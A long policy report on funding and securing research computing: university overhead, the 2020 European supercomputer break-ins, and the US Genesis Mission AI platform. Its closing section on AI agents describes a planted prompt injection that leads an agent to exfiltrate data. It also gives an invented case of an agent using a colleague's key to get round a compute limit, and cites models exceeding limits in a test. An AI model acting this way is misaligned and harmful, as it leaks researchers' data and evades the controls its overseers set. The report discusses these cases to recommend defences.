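Indiana University has tried to help small research groups directly. Its SecureMyResearch service has handled more than 1,100 cases since 2020, advised on over $500 million of funded research and reached 90 per cent of the university's departments, according to Internet2's *Secure Research Environments Phase 1*. The service offers computing systems that its staff have already secured, because researchers who find the approved option too awkward will choose another. These figures show that researchers will ask for help when it is easy to get, but they do not measure how many break-ins the service prevented. Indiana may also have more security expertise than most universities.

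### Why no single project buys security

A project can charge its grant directly for some security, such as an enclave for one set of patient records. Firewalls, login systems and the staff who watch the network serve the whole campus, so the university normally covers them from overhead. Federal rules generally bar a university from billing one grant directly for a service it treats as overhead.

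Each university negotiates an overhead rate with the government. The rate applies to only part of a grant, excluding large equipment, student tuition and most of the money passed to partner institutions. When an AI laboratory buys a server full of graphics chips, the campus therefore has another valuable machine to protect but receives no overhead from the purchase.

In this invented example, a university has 200 AI grants, each with direct costs of $1 million a year. Each grant spends $150,000 on servers and $50,000 on tuition, which leaves an overhead base of $800,000. The university spends $4 million, or 5 per cent of its overhead income, on a security programme for these projects.

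| Invented example, per year | Negotiated rate of 50% | Rate of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead from one grant | $400,000 | $120,000 |
| Overhead from 200 grants | $80 million | $24 million |
| 5 per cent of overhead, for security | $4 million | $1.2 million |
| Shortfall in the security programme | None | $2.8 million |

To keep the whole programme at the lower rate, the university would have to give it a sixth of all its overhead income or try to collect the missing $2.8 million from the 200 projects, at $14,000 each. That is only 1.4 per cent of a project's direct costs, but a professor who could refuse to pay would have good reason to, because the project would save $14,000 while most of the added risk would fall on the other 199.

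Even under the negotiated system, some universities have little reason to spend more on security. Since 1991 federal rules have capped the administrative part of a university's overhead, which often includes central computing services, at 26 per cent of the base. In the example, the cap would be $208,000 per grant. If the university's true administrative cost were 30 per cent, or $240,000, it would already be paying the remaining $32,000 itself. It would also have to pay the full cost of any new security requirement that counted as administrative.

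A higher overhead rate does not guarantee better security, because overhead reimburses the university for its general costs and administrators can spend the money on something else. At the Department of Energy's laboratories, a separate budget line pays for much of the cybersecurity. A similar line in university grants would better protect the money for security, although each agency would have to decide how much of the cost of a shared campus network to attribute to its own projects.

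### The 15 per cent caps

In 2025 four agencies announced a 15 per cent cap on the overhead rate they pay universities: NIH in February, the Department of Energy in April, NSF in May and the Pentagon soon after. NIH argued that private foundations often pay that rate or less, and that the savings could support more research. Universities answered that foundations can pay low rates because federal overhead covers most of the shared costs.

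Federal judges in Massachusetts struck down all four caps by October 2025, and an appeals court upheld the ruling against the NIH cap in January 2026. For fiscal 2026, Congress also barred agencies from changing the existing overhead rules and told them to work with its appropriations committees on a better way to set rates, according to FABBS's *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026).

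The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027, published in April, again seeks a 15 per cent cap on overhead at NIH despite the court orders and the congressional ban, according to Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). A budget request does not change the law, so universities could still charge their negotiated rates. NSF set no limit on overhead in its September 2025 call for the NAIRR operations centre.

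The uncertainty may affect security anyway, because a university that expects to lose 70 per cent of its overhead, as in the example, will hesitate to hire permanent security staff. Large cuts to research budgets would have a similar effect even without a cap. If the hypothetical university lost half its grants but kept its 50 per cent rate, its security funding would fall from $4 million to $2 million, while the campus network would be nearly as hard to defend as before.

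### Spending on AI security research

Governments also pay universities to study how to make AI systems secure. The official US categories do not show how much goes to AI security alone, so this spending cannot be compared with the total for AI research. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) puts the fiscal 2026 request for AI research and development at $2.8 billion, which includes work on the security and resilience of AI systems. A separate category for cybersecurity and privacy also includes secure AI, so adding the two could count the same project twice.

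In its budget request, NSF reports $635.65 million for AI in fiscal 2024 and asks for $655.23 million for fiscal 2026, but warns that its categories may overlap. AAU (2026), an association of research universities, puts NSF's AI spending at $700 million a year.

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* suggests moving 5 to 10 per cent of existing AI research money to security and assurance, which would be $140 million to $280 million of the government-wide request, or $33 million to $66 million at NSF. The memo argues that companies will fix failures that annoy their customers but will spend too little on research with no quick return, such as defending AI hardware against foreign governments. This is a reasonable case for public money, but the memo does not say how much agencies already spend, and it counts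 research on how AI agents behave as assurance, so the shift could do less for security than the percentages suggest.

NSF is still working out what AI security research to fund. D'Amico (2026) reports in *Securing AI Systems* that the National Academies held a two-day meeting on the subject in April 2026 at NSF's request, and that an issue paper on research priorities will follow. NAIRR already supports some of this research. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that used NAIRR computers to test whether an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code into output that still looked normal. The team found that this was a real risk, including for the many researchers who now use such assistants to write software.

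## The 2020 break-ins at European supercomputers and what followed

Poor security at one university can endanger other institutions, because its researchers often have accounts on supercomputers elsewhere. In May 2020 publicly funded computing centres in Britain, Germany, Switzerland and other countries discovered that intruders had got in through such accounts. Many of the centres closed their machines to users for days or weeks. Nearly all the centres' work was open science, so the episode is a good test of the view that systems used for such work need only modest protection.

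### How the break-ins came to light

The intruders had entered many of the centres months earlier. Buchmüller (2020), in *Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security*, places these intrusions between November 2019 and March 2020. Buchmüller ran the supercomputing facility at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), one of the centres that had to close.

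According to Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, the staff of ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer in Edinburgh, learned of the problem from the British branch of their supplier, the computer maker Cray. The Jülich centre in Germany had told Cray's German branch, which told the British one. Cray then found traces of the same attack on ARCHER, and the operators closed the machine on 11 May.

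James Davenport led the response at the University of Bath, which had a much smaller machine called Balena. A warning reached Bath's system administrator late that evening, in a forwarded email with an uninformative subject line. Two days later Davenport found out that the university's mail system was treating messages about the incident as spam. That afternoon the administrator concluded that intruders had compromised Balena too, and took it offline.

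The Swiss national centre closed outside access on 14 May. bwHPC's *IT security incident* lists five unavailable systems in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, and Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* reports that Jülich shut down three more.

| Machine or centre | Closed to users | Open again |
|---|---|---|
| ARCHER, Edinburgh | 11 May | 21 May |
| Balena, Bath | 13 May | 22 May |
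| Swiss national centre (CSCS) | 14 May | By 27 May |
| SuperMUC-NG, near Munich | Mid-May | After 1 June |
| Two machines at KIT, Karlsruhe | Mid-May | Mid-June |

Some centres found no intruders but still took precautions. The Flemish centres cancelled every user's existing login keys (VSC, *Security measures 20 May 2020*, 2020), while Göttingen stayed open and asked users to delete keys they no longer needed.

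### From one account to the next

Researchers usually log in to a supercomputer with SSH, a program for encrypted remote access. Instead of typing a password each time, a user can create a pair of digital keys, put the public key on every machine they want to reach, and keep the private key themselves. They can protect the private key with a passphrase, but SSH also accepts a blank one. As Davenport points out, a centre's administrators see only the public key, so they cannot tell whether the user has protected the private key or where it is stored.

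Many users had left private keys on the supercomputers. An intruder who got into one centre could collect those keys and replace the login program with a version that recorded passwords. Buchmüller reports that the intruders used keys that had no passphrase straight away and may have cracked the passphrases on some others later. They then read connection logs, settings and users' command histories to see which other machines each person used. The list of those machines that SSH keeps to warn users about impostor servers also showed the intruders where to go next.

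A stolen account gives an intruder only the permissions of an ordinary user. On most of the affected systems, the intruders also installed a hidden program that gave them full administrative control. On two systems, investigators found the programs the intruders had used to first gain this control. Both seemed to be based on published demonstrations of flaws that security researchers had catalogued in 2017 and 2018, so prompt updates might have stopped the intruders from taking control of those two systems.

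Davenport, however, believes that the intruders at Bath used a previously unreported flaw, and in June 2026 he still did not know what it was. Bath updated Balena's software only about once a year, because jobs could run for a week and emptying the machine could take longer. The company that had assembled Balena had also gone out of business. So the need to keep jobs running slowed repairs at Bath, even if faster repairs would not have stopped this attack.

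### Why one careless institution is enough

Researchers in Britain typically start on a small university machine and move to larger ones, and the heaviest users get accounts on as many machines as they can. A key left on one machine could therefore give access to another, even when the two differed as much in cost as Balena (£1.2 million) and ARCHER (£43 million).

Suppose a centre has users at 40 institutions, and each institution has a 2 per cent chance per year of losing a working login to a thief. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one stolen login in a given year is 1 − (1 − 0.02)⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent.

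| Invented example | Yearly chance that a stolen login works |
|---|---|
| All 40 institutions have a 2% risk | 55% |
| One institution halves its risk to 1% | 55% |
| One institution's risk rises to 30% | 68% |
| The centre adds a check that stops nine in ten stolen logins | 8% |

One careless institution greatly increases the risk to the centre. One institution being careful makes almost no difference, and the centre gains far more by adding its own check. In practice the risks are not independent, because each theft helps the thief commit others, so break-ins tend to come in waves.

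The institution with the weakest security may not be the smallest. Davenport told his university's management that the attack had probably entered Britain through ARCHER and reached Bath through other centres. ARCHER, a national machine with professional staff, may therefore have exposed a university with 400 supercomputer users.

Bath had roughly followed the approach recommended by the case for modest security. It allowed no sensitive data on its supercomputer, Balena, and had no separate plan for a break-in there. But Balena accounts were still valuable, because their passwords were also users' main university passwords, which gave access to email and to the online exams due to start on 18 May. Davenport decided not to make all 25,000 people at the university change their passwords just before the exams, although that would have been standard practice. He required it only of those who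 had used Balena between 3 and 15 May. There was no evidence that the intruders had recorded passwords, but he acknowledged that this was hard to rule out.

### What the intruders wanted

Nobody has publicly established who carried out the attacks or why. The security team of the European Grid Infrastructure (EGI), a federation of research computing centres, offered an early theory in an analysis quoted in Duo's *Supercomputer sites still struggling after attacks*. It described a group that moved between academic centres to mine cryptocurrency, or earn digital money by running calculations. At one victim, the mining ran only at night to avoid detection. EGI (2020) had no evidence of break-ins at the federation's data centres.

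Duo distinguishes these attacks from a second group in which the intruders installed only a backdoor and a tool to erase their traces. Edinburgh denied that the attack on ARCHER was related to mining, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). Davenport suspects the mining may have been camouflage.

Others thought the intruders wanted research on Covid-19. This was plausible because ARCHER was running some of that research, and CISA's *APT Groups Target Healthcare and Essential Services* shows that US and British agencies were already investigating attempts to steal Covid-19 research. Dieter Kranzlmüller, director of the Leibniz centre near Munich, which runs SuperMUC-NG, disagreed in LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020). He said that the centre had no major coronavirus projects when the first break-ins happened, that outsiders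 would find its specialised data hard to use, and that scientists would publish the results anyway. This is the usual argument that open science contains little worth stealing, and it may well be right about the intruders' motive, but they broke in all the same.

Kranzlmüller also said that his staff would notice at once if power use jumped or someone copied out large amounts of data. This claim is less reassuring, because a thief could copy data slowly, and intruders had been inside many European centres for weeks or months before the general alarm.

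The intruders' network addresses are weak evidence of who they were. Some connections came from a university in Shanghai, but probably through computers there that the attackers had already hijacked. Such evidence can also be faked, as in an older French case described by Gabriel (2023) in *Security operations*. Investigators traced stolen computing time to one French machine, whose logs showed a login from a Chinese address. They then discovered that the address had never been in use, and that somebody had planted the evidence after the theft came to light. Gabriel, a member of EGI's security team, attributes the deception to an insider.

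It is also unclear what the intruders took in 2020. Edinburgh found no evidence that they had affected research or personal data. Davenport reported no evidence either way at Bath. A lack of evidence is less reassuring when logs have been erased. With full control of a machine, the intruders could have copied a model's weights or altered its training data. ARCHER's staff restored some files to their earlier state and scanned others for malicious programs, but such a scan would not detect a changed number in a scientist's results.

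### What scientists lost

The closures mostly delayed research rather than destroying it. SuperMUC-NG kept running the jobs it already had, but users could not reach their results. CSCS kept producing Switzerland's weather forecasts throughout (CSCS, 2020), which shows that a centre can shut out most users and still keep urgent work running.

ARCHER had about 120,000 processor cores and ran at 83 per cent of capacity in April. At that rate, ten completely idle days would have meant losing about 24 million core-hours (a core-hour is one core running for one hour). The real loss may have been smaller, as *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020) gives the machine's use in May as 80 per cent. Queued jobs may have kept running, or the figure may leave out the days when the machine was closed.

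Some centres reopened with restrictions. The Leibniz centre planned to admit users only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., when its staff could watch them more closely. From mid-June KIT's machines accepted passwords but not SSH keys, so researchers could not connect the machines to automated experiments. Kranzlmüller expected some of the new measures to last and to restrict the openness scientists were used to.

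The closure cost ARCHER's operator nothing under its service contract. The operator was EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, and the contract measured how fast its staff answered the telephone, resolved simple queries and registered new users. Poor scores could lead to service credits, which EPCC would owe its funder. In May the closure delayed so many queries that EPCC lost three points. But it gained 15 points over the quarter for answering the telephone promptly, on a total of 14 calls, only five of them from users of the machine. It finished well on the right side and owed no credits. (A separate contract may have covered the hardware.)

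The contract for the next machine, ARCHER2, also sets a minimum availability of 96.5 per cent. Closing for ten days in a 91-day quarter would reduce availability to 89 per cent. The operator therefore has a reason to prevent break-ins but also, unless the funder makes an exception for security, a reason to keep the machine open when it only suspects one.

### Stronger logins

ARCHER required both a password and a key when it reopened. KIT went further, adding a one-time code from a phone app or small hardware device as a second proof of identity within about two months of restarting its machines.

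KIT's system also solves much of the conflict between security and automation. According to Buchmüller, it has two kinds of SSH key:

- An interactive key can run any command, but works for only an hour after the user enters a one-time code, and expires after six months.
- A command key needs no code, so a program can use it unattended. It can run only one command, from one address or a small group of addresses, and expires after a month. An administrator has to approve it.

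A thief who steals a command key can therefore do little with it. Users complained mostly about ordinary problems. Some lost their only registered device, and others had so many devices that the server, whose limits were too low, rejected their codes.

According to KIT (2020), its employees already used hardware devices to log in to accounting and campus-management systems before the attack, and the same devices now worked for the supercomputers. KIT had thus protected its administrative systems with a second factor, but not its largest computers. Cost cannot fully explain this, since KIT added the second factor within weeks once it had to. The concern about automated work was more serious, but the two kinds of key show that it was manageable.

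The danger was also well known. Older slides by EGI's security team attribute a large majority of incidents to stolen or weak SSH credentials, and list several from 2009 and 2010. The team complained that it could not require centres to adopt a second factor. Some centres that escaped the 2020 attacks were also slow to strengthen their logins. Aachen was not affected, and RWTH Aachen's *Protecting the HPC account with MFA* (2023) was still introducing users to multi-factor authentication in January of that year, with the 2020 attacks as its opening example.

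### Sharing warnings

Davenport most strongly criticises the poor communication. Regional centres in Britain kept information to themselves, he says, so universities with no link to one were much worse off than Bath. His own university was also slow to spread the news internally, and its chief executive was "pretty angry" to have heard so late.

Some of this has improved. IRIS, which coordinates computing for several British research fields, has agreed with EGI's team to exchange signs of an attack, such as the fingerprints of malicious files, so that each can search its own systems. But such agreements work only if somebody at each centre reads the warnings. In earlier exercises, EGI's team found outdated contact details, slow replies and too little skill in examining hacked machines.

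In March 2023 the team ran a much larger exercise with 58 computing centres and four organisations, in which staff had to stop a simulated network of malicious programs. The exercise exposed a weakness in federated access: when an institution cancelled a user's identity, the digital passes that other centres had issued to that user remained valid for some time. An intruder could therefore have kept using a stolen account at some centres after a different centre had identified it as stolen. Gabriel says that the organisers have since dealt with the delay.

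Everyday monitoring can still favour access over protection. Three weeks before the closures, the same security team, EGI CSIRT (2020), explained in a briefing that automatic checks tested whether services were running and whether access rules were open enough, but not whether they were too open. A site could therefore improve its results by switching the rules off. After a user reported a problem, the team tested whether outsiders could write to storage belonging to ATLAS, a particle-physics experiment at CERN, and followed up seven cases.

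### Logins at the new AI centres

Britain and the European Union have since built public machines specifically for AI. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers with EU and national money, gives companies and researchers computing time through centres called AI Factories.

Isambard-AI, which opened fully in July 2025, avoids permanent login keys. Users first prove who they are through their home institution, and the system then gives them an SSH certificate that expires within a day. A copy left on another centre's disk soon becomes useless, so this closes the main route that the intruders took in 2020. It does not remove the dependence on other institutions, because a thief who fully controls a university account could request a new certificate. (The next section covers federated access in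 the US Genesis Mission.)

The AI Factories also want to attract small companies, and EuroHPC offers them small amounts of computing time within days. Light checks are sensible for a short trial, as long as the user cannot reach anyone else's files. A company that wants to train a large model needs more scrutiny, and larger requests do take longer. The amount of public money spent on these machines is a poor guide to how well they are protected. The British government, for example, announced £225 million for Isambard-AI without specifying how much was for security.

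### Later break-ins, known and unknown

Better logins would not have stopped the SharePoint attacks of July 2025, which affected Fermilab, because the attackers used a flaw in Microsoft's software and needed no password. The US Department of Energy confirmed they had also reached the National Nuclear Security Administration, but said they had affected very few systems. It partly credited its wide use of Microsoft's cloud services, which did not have the flaw. Davenport thinks research centres should learn from how cloud companies update their machines. He replaced Balena with a system that has two sets of login computers, so staff can update one while researchers use the other.

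Even a security team can be slow to update. In 2019 attackers broke into the server that held EGI's internal documents, nearly three weeks after a critical flaw in its software became public. The security team lost its normal email and documentation when it needed them. Gabriel explains that responsibility for the ten-year-old system had passed from one administrator to another, and that the arrangement would probably have failed a proper risk assessment.

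Public reports undercount such incidents. Gabriel's presentation has a section on "Highly Sensitive Incidents" whose only slide is intentionally blank. In June 2025 EGI CSIRT (2025) met to review the incidents of the previous four months, but its public notice gives no details of them. A centre may have good reasons not to disclose an incident, such as a police investigation or a flaw that others have not yet fixed. But non-disclosure makes it harder for funders to judge how much security is worth buying.

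In April 2026 Heidelberg University closed the login computers of its Helix supercomputer. Its public notice, *HPC not available due to linux security vulnerability*, attributes the closure to a flaw in the Linux operating system in its title but to a "serious security breach" in its text, so users could not tell whether anyone had broken in.

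## The Genesis Mission: security in a fast national AI programme

The Genesis Mission is a US government programme to link the Department of Energy's supercomputers, data and laboratories with commercial AI models and hundreds of outside institutions. Like the European centres that intruders entered in 2020, it depends on many institutions to look after their users' accounts. It also adds AI agents that can act for those users. Because the programme is new, the department had a chance to decide how to secure it before building it, a chance the reformers at Los Alamos never had.

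### What the programme connects

President Trump launched the mission on 24 November 2025 with the White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025), which compares it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order makes the Energy Secretary responsible for the American Science and Security Platform, a single system for running simulations, training AI models and using federal scientific data. Darío Gil, the Department of Energy's under secretary for science, directs the mission. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade, according to the department's first-anniversary fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026).

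All 17 national laboratories contribute experts to the team that builds the platform's infrastructure. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, from April 2026, describes a platform that combines commercial clouds, supercomputers and experimental facilities. Scientists would use it to train models with up to a trillion parameters and to run hundreds of AI agents at once on long tasks. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out with other software. The platform has to work in open, restricted and classified environments, so its designers must provide for both public research and weapons work.

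Much of the unclassified computing will come through the American Science Cloud. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Genesis Mission's AI-Driven Research to Strengthen US Grid* describes it as a secure, federated cloud that combines the laboratories' resources. Its 17 initial infrastructure partners include the supercomputing centres at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley, and a data platform at Fermilab. Fermilab's contract gives its operator little financial reason to improve cybersecurity.

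In July 2026 the mission grew to 20 federal agencies, which together pledged more than $5 billion, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The Pentagon expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the next year. NSF promised more than $400 million for 20 test beds and $100 million for preparing datasets. These pledges don't form a single budget that Gil controls, and some depended on money Congress had not yet approved.

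Companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and similar help. A laboratory can use these contributions to train a model, but it can't easily use them to hire someone to monitor its network.

### Security in the executive order

The order requires the Secretary to run the platform in a way that meets "security requirements consistent with its national security and competitiveness mission", including rules on classification, the supply chain and federal cybersecurity. For collaborators outside the federal government, the Secretary must introduce "uniform and stringent" cybersecurity standards and ensure "the highest standards of vetting and authorization". The order only encourages other agencies to adopt security measures matched to their risks, although FISMA already binds them.

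The Genesis Mission is closer to a security-first approach than most of the earlier cases, because its security requirements date from the programme's first day. However, the order provides no money for meeting them and gives no security official the power to delay a launch. It also sets no date for the vetting procedures or the standards for outsiders. Cybersecurity appears in only one of the tasks with a deadline, the plan for adding datasets.

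| Days allowed | Date | Task | What the department has shown in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific challenges | 26 challenges, in February |
| 90 | 22 February | Identify available computing | 17 infrastructure partners, in slides from March |
| 120 | 24 March | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add datasets with "appropriate risk-based cybersecurity measures" | Apparently no published plan |
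| 270 | 21 August | Seek to demonstrate a first working capability | A video of the platform, on 22 July |

The department's deadline for planning how to protect its data came 150 days before its deadline for demonstrating a working system. But the order doesn't make the demonstration depend on the plan. Officials could meet the later deadline with a platform whose access rules were unfinished, as long as it could work on one of the scientific challenges.

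The order also requires a report to the president within a year and every year after that. The report must cover the platform's capabilities, the connections between laboratories, user participation, research results (including publications), partnerships, and any help or new powers the department needs. Security is not on the list. Officials could mention it under capabilities or needs, but they don't have to report break-ins or missing controls.

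### What the department delivered

According to a Department of Energy presentation of 27 March 2026, a "DOE-wide expert group is devising cybersecurity and user vetting plan". The presentation came three days after the deadline for the data plan, but it doesn't show that the department missed that deadline. The deadline applies to a plan about datasets, whereas the expert group was also working on who could use the American Science Cloud. A separate clause of the order covers vetting and sets no deadline. The department may have given the White House a data plan on time and kept it private, which the order allows.

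The presentation is better evidence about the order of the work. Ten days earlier, the department had invited research teams to apply for funding, and had already named its infrastructure partners. It was therefore recruiting users before it had settled how to vet them. This was not necessarily unsafe, since the department didn't announce the main set of winners until July, and the group could have finished its work by then.

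The same slides also suggest that the designers considered security early. Their diagram of the American Science Cloud has a layer for authentication, access control and "risk ownership", and lists secure enclaves among the basic services. A related group of teams that develops AI models includes a team for safety and security. The diagram doesn't show whether the security functions work.

The department showed the platform at a summit in Washington on 22 July, a month before the 270-day deadline. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that the audience saw a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of them. Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, said a platform now existed. Johney Green, who directs the Savannah River laboratory, looked forward to using it "as it emerges", which suggests it was still incomplete. It is unclear whether the video alone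 satisfied the order, which directs the Secretary to seek to demonstrate an "initial operating capability".

According to the video, researchers can choose an AI model, generate a key and start work, with "no waiting on procurement". They can also build and connect their own tools. This removes paperwork that delays scientists, but some of that paperwork gives security staff a chance to ask what a tool does and where it sends data. The platform would need automatic checks to replace that review.

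### One login for many institutions

The platform relies on federated access. A user from a laboratory, university or company signs in once with an identity that their own institution has verified, and can then reach the mission's resources. Gina Tourassi, who leads computing at Oak Ridge, said at the summit that her colleagues had spent several months on the technical and administrative problems of single sign-on.

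A single login can improve security by giving the department one place to require a second proof of identity, record activity and cancel a stolen account. Without it, researchers would need separate accounts on many machines, an arrangement the 2020 intruders exploited. But a single login also makes each account more valuable to a thief, and cancelling a stolen account only works if every connected system acts on the cancellation quickly.

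The risk of a stolen login also rises with the number of institutions. The previous section's invented example had a centre with users at 40 institutions, each with a 2 per cent chance per year of having a working login stolen. By October 2026 the Genesis Mission had projects at 369 institutions. The table applies the same invented risk to 40 and 369 institutions, again assuming that the thefts are independent.

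| Yearly chance that at least one stolen login works | 40 institutions | 369 institutions |
|---|---|---|
| No further check | 55% | Over 99.9% |
| A check that stops nine in ten stolen logins | 8% | 52% |
| A check that stops 99 in 100 | 0.8% | 7% |

The larger programme needs a check that lets through a tenth as many stolen logins to have roughly the same risk as the smaller one. The real risk is unknown, and some of the 369 institutions may have few or no users. But a programme of this size should expect some stolen logins, so its safety depends heavily on limiting what each account can reach and detecting thefts quickly.

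### What the funding rewards

The mission's main call for research proposals, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), offered $293.76 million. Reviewers judged applications by these criteria, in descending order of importance:

1. Scientific or technical merit and impact
2. Approach and feasibility
3. Team, resources and management
4. Commercial potential, for applied energy technology only
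5. Budget and cost-effectiveness

None of the detailed questions under these headings covers how a team would protect its data, models or accounts. A reviewer could raise a security weakness under a general question about the project's risks, but is not required to. The official who makes the final choice may also consider other factors, such as a commitment to share results. In April the department added the availability of computing to these factors, but not security, according to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026).

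The department separately checks every application for improper foreign influence and can reject one on those grounds. Applicants can't appeal. It may also vet individuals before they use its computers. These checks are mainly research security. They may keep out a dishonest partner, but they don't reveal security lapses by an honest one, such as a private key left on an old server.

There is a reasonable case for not scoring security. A brilliant proposal shouldn't lose to a dull one that describes its security better, and reviewers who know fusion physics may be poor judges of network defence. It would make more sense to require the same minimum security from every winner. The call lists 41 administrative and policy provisions for awards, including research-security training and a ban on certain telecommunications equipment, but none of their titles mentions cybersecurity. General federal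 grant rules do require "reasonable" protection, and individual agreements may add more.

The call does fund research on making AI systems secure. Under one of its 21 topics, cybersecurity for AI-driven science, the department asks for tools that can find weaknesses in scientific models, detect false data in training sets and stop attacks while a model runs. It warns that intruders might corrupt a model so that it supports wrong scientific conclusions, and that the open, collaborative nature of scientific computing might make this worse.

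Old Dominion University leads one of the winning projects, a nine-month feasibility study with the Jefferson laboratory on guardrails that would detect cyberattacks and altered data. Nine-month projects receive between $500,000 and $750,000 under the call's rules. Such research could eventually protect the platform, but it doesn't repair the servers researchers use now.

The mission does not appear to have published a separate security budget. Early in 2026 Gil declined to give even a total cost, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. The Office of Science has its own budget line for protecting its laboratories, so some of the money may come from there. Without a figure, outsiders can't tell whether spending on security has grown with the number of users. A university that joins will probably have to cover its own share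 of security costs from overhead.

### Lee's criticism and Gil's account

Ian Lee argued in *The Genesis Mission has a security problem* (June 2026) that the department was connecting its supercomputers faster than it was securing them. Lee supports the mission. He works for ShorePoint, which sells IT security services to federal agencies and could gain from the spending he recommends.

Lee writes that security on federal supercomputers has always come second to performance. Laboratories kept the machines in enclaves or behind an air gap, which is a physical separation from outside networks, and admitted a small number of vetted researchers. He thinks this was sensible at the time. The mission changes those conditions all at once, and he sees four areas in which protection lags behind:

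- Federated access: one job may now use a laboratory's supercomputer, a commercial cloud and a shared data store, so excessive permissions in one place can expose the others.
- The software supply chain: a corrupted container could run on sensitive federal machines, much as attackers once reached many organisations through the software company SolarWinds.
- Monitoring: laboratories lack the activity records, the models of normal behaviour and the analysts they would need to notice a misused account among so many users.
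- Controls: frameworks such as NIST SP 800-53 are a good foundation, but offer too little practical guidance for the largest AI jobs.

His history applies more to the weapons laboratories than to the open ones. Oak Ridge and Argonne have served outside scientists for years, so the mission enlarges an existing risk there. He also cites no break-in, test result or count of flaws for the platform itself.

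Gil had given FedScoop a more reassuring account a few months earlier, before Lee's article appeared. He said that everything his teams did had included "a red-team, blue-team element" from the first day. A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses and a blue team defends it. The department's teams simulate attacks by AI, improve their defences and repeat the exercise. Gil said he had seen this built into recent demonstrations, and that staff were also considering counterintelligence and how to share information.

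The public evidence supports Lee on several points. Department of Energy staff described single sign-on as a hard problem they had only recently worked through. Audits in 2026 found errors in the department's inventory of critical software and gaps in its risk monitoring, although the auditors did not examine the Genesis platform specifically. The department's *AI Security and Safety*, a guide for Genesis teams, lists NIST's adaptation of SP 800-53 for AI agents as still in development. The department was therefore planning to run hundreds of agents before the government had finished its main standard for securing them.

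Gil's claim rests mostly on his own word. The department has apparently not published how many exercises its teams ran, what they found, or whether a finding ever delayed a release. It has good reason to keep the details secret, since a list of weaknesses would help attackers. But it could still publish how many serious flaws the teams found and how long the repairs took, which would give Congress something to check.

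Both men could be right, because a red team can attack each new component from the first day while the rules about who may log in remain unfinished. Their accounts also concern different stages of the work. A red team tests what has already been built, whereas Lee wants security staff to help choose the design. The US spy satellite agency that the Rudman panel admired in 1999 gave its security officials that role. The department hasn't said publicly whether Gil's teams have similar authority.

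Lee's other proposals are modest. He wants assessments of each supercomputer's actual risks instead of generic FISMA checklists, more money for monitoring, shared incident reports, and support for the informal meetings where security engineers from different laboratories exchange information. Supporting these meetings would cost very little, and the poor communication between British centres in 2020 is a good argument for doing so.

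### What AI agents add

Attackers may be able to redirect an agent by planting text for it to read. The department's guide for Genesis teams warns in particular against an agent that can do all of the following: read private data, take in material from outside and send information out.

Suppose an agent has access to a partner's unpublished measurements and searches the web for related papers. In one of those papers, an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the measurements to a certain address. If the agent obeys, the attacker gets the data, and the logs show what looks like normal activity by a legitimate user's agent. The guide recommends removing one of the three abilities, or putting a person or an enforced control between them. In this example, the platform could block connections to unknown addresses, so the attacker would not get the data even if the agent obeyed.

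An agent can also cause a security problem when no attacker is involved. Suppose a chemist tells an agent to finish a simulation by morning, and the project's computing time runs out overnight. The agent finds a colleague's login key in a shared folder and uses it to finish the job on the colleague's computing time. It has completed the task by getting around a limit and using an account without permission.

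A small university group may have nobody watching its agent at night, so the misuse could go unnoticed until the colleague ran short of computing time.

This case is invented, but the OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face's database in July 2026 had also gone past a limit while pursuing a goal. That happened in a company's internal test without the usual safeguards, so it doesn't show how often an agent would misbehave on a scientific platform. It supports the guide's advice that a written instruction such as "never delete files" can't replace an access control. An agent may look for a way around a restriction, and only a limit outside the model, in the operating system or the job scheduler, will reliably stop it.

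The guide therefore recommends that teams start agents with read-only access and give them their own identities, with short-lived credentials where possible. If an agent uses a scientist's full account, it can do anything the scientist can, and investigators may be unable to tell which of them took a particular action. Teams should also be able to stop an agent without relying on its cooperation, for example by cancelling its credentials. Some of the mission's agents may control laboratory equipment, so the guide also recommends emergency stops and safety limits in hardware or software that the agent cannot change.

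A person should approve the most serious actions, such as deleting data, starting expensive jobs or changing permissions. Reviewing these requests becomes difficult at the scale the department plans. In an invented example, the platform runs 300 agents, each agent takes 1,000 actions a day, and a person needs 30 seconds to review one request.

| Share of actions that need approval | Requests per day | Staff time per day |
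|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15,000 | 125 hours |
| 1% | 3,000 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 300 | 2.5 hours |

At 5 per cent, 16 people would spend their whole working day approving requests, and they would soon stop reading the requests. To avoid this, the guide advises teams to tighten permissions until few actions need approval. For example, if an agent cannot write to shared storage, nobody has to review requests to do so.

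This is good practical advice, but it leaves enforcement to each institution and doesn't replace local rules. It also tells teams to report an incident to their own institution, so if one university discovers that a popular add-on for agents is stealing data, 368 others may keep using it until somebody passes the warning on. The department may have other channels for sharing such warnings, and a central platform could block the add-on for everyone at once.

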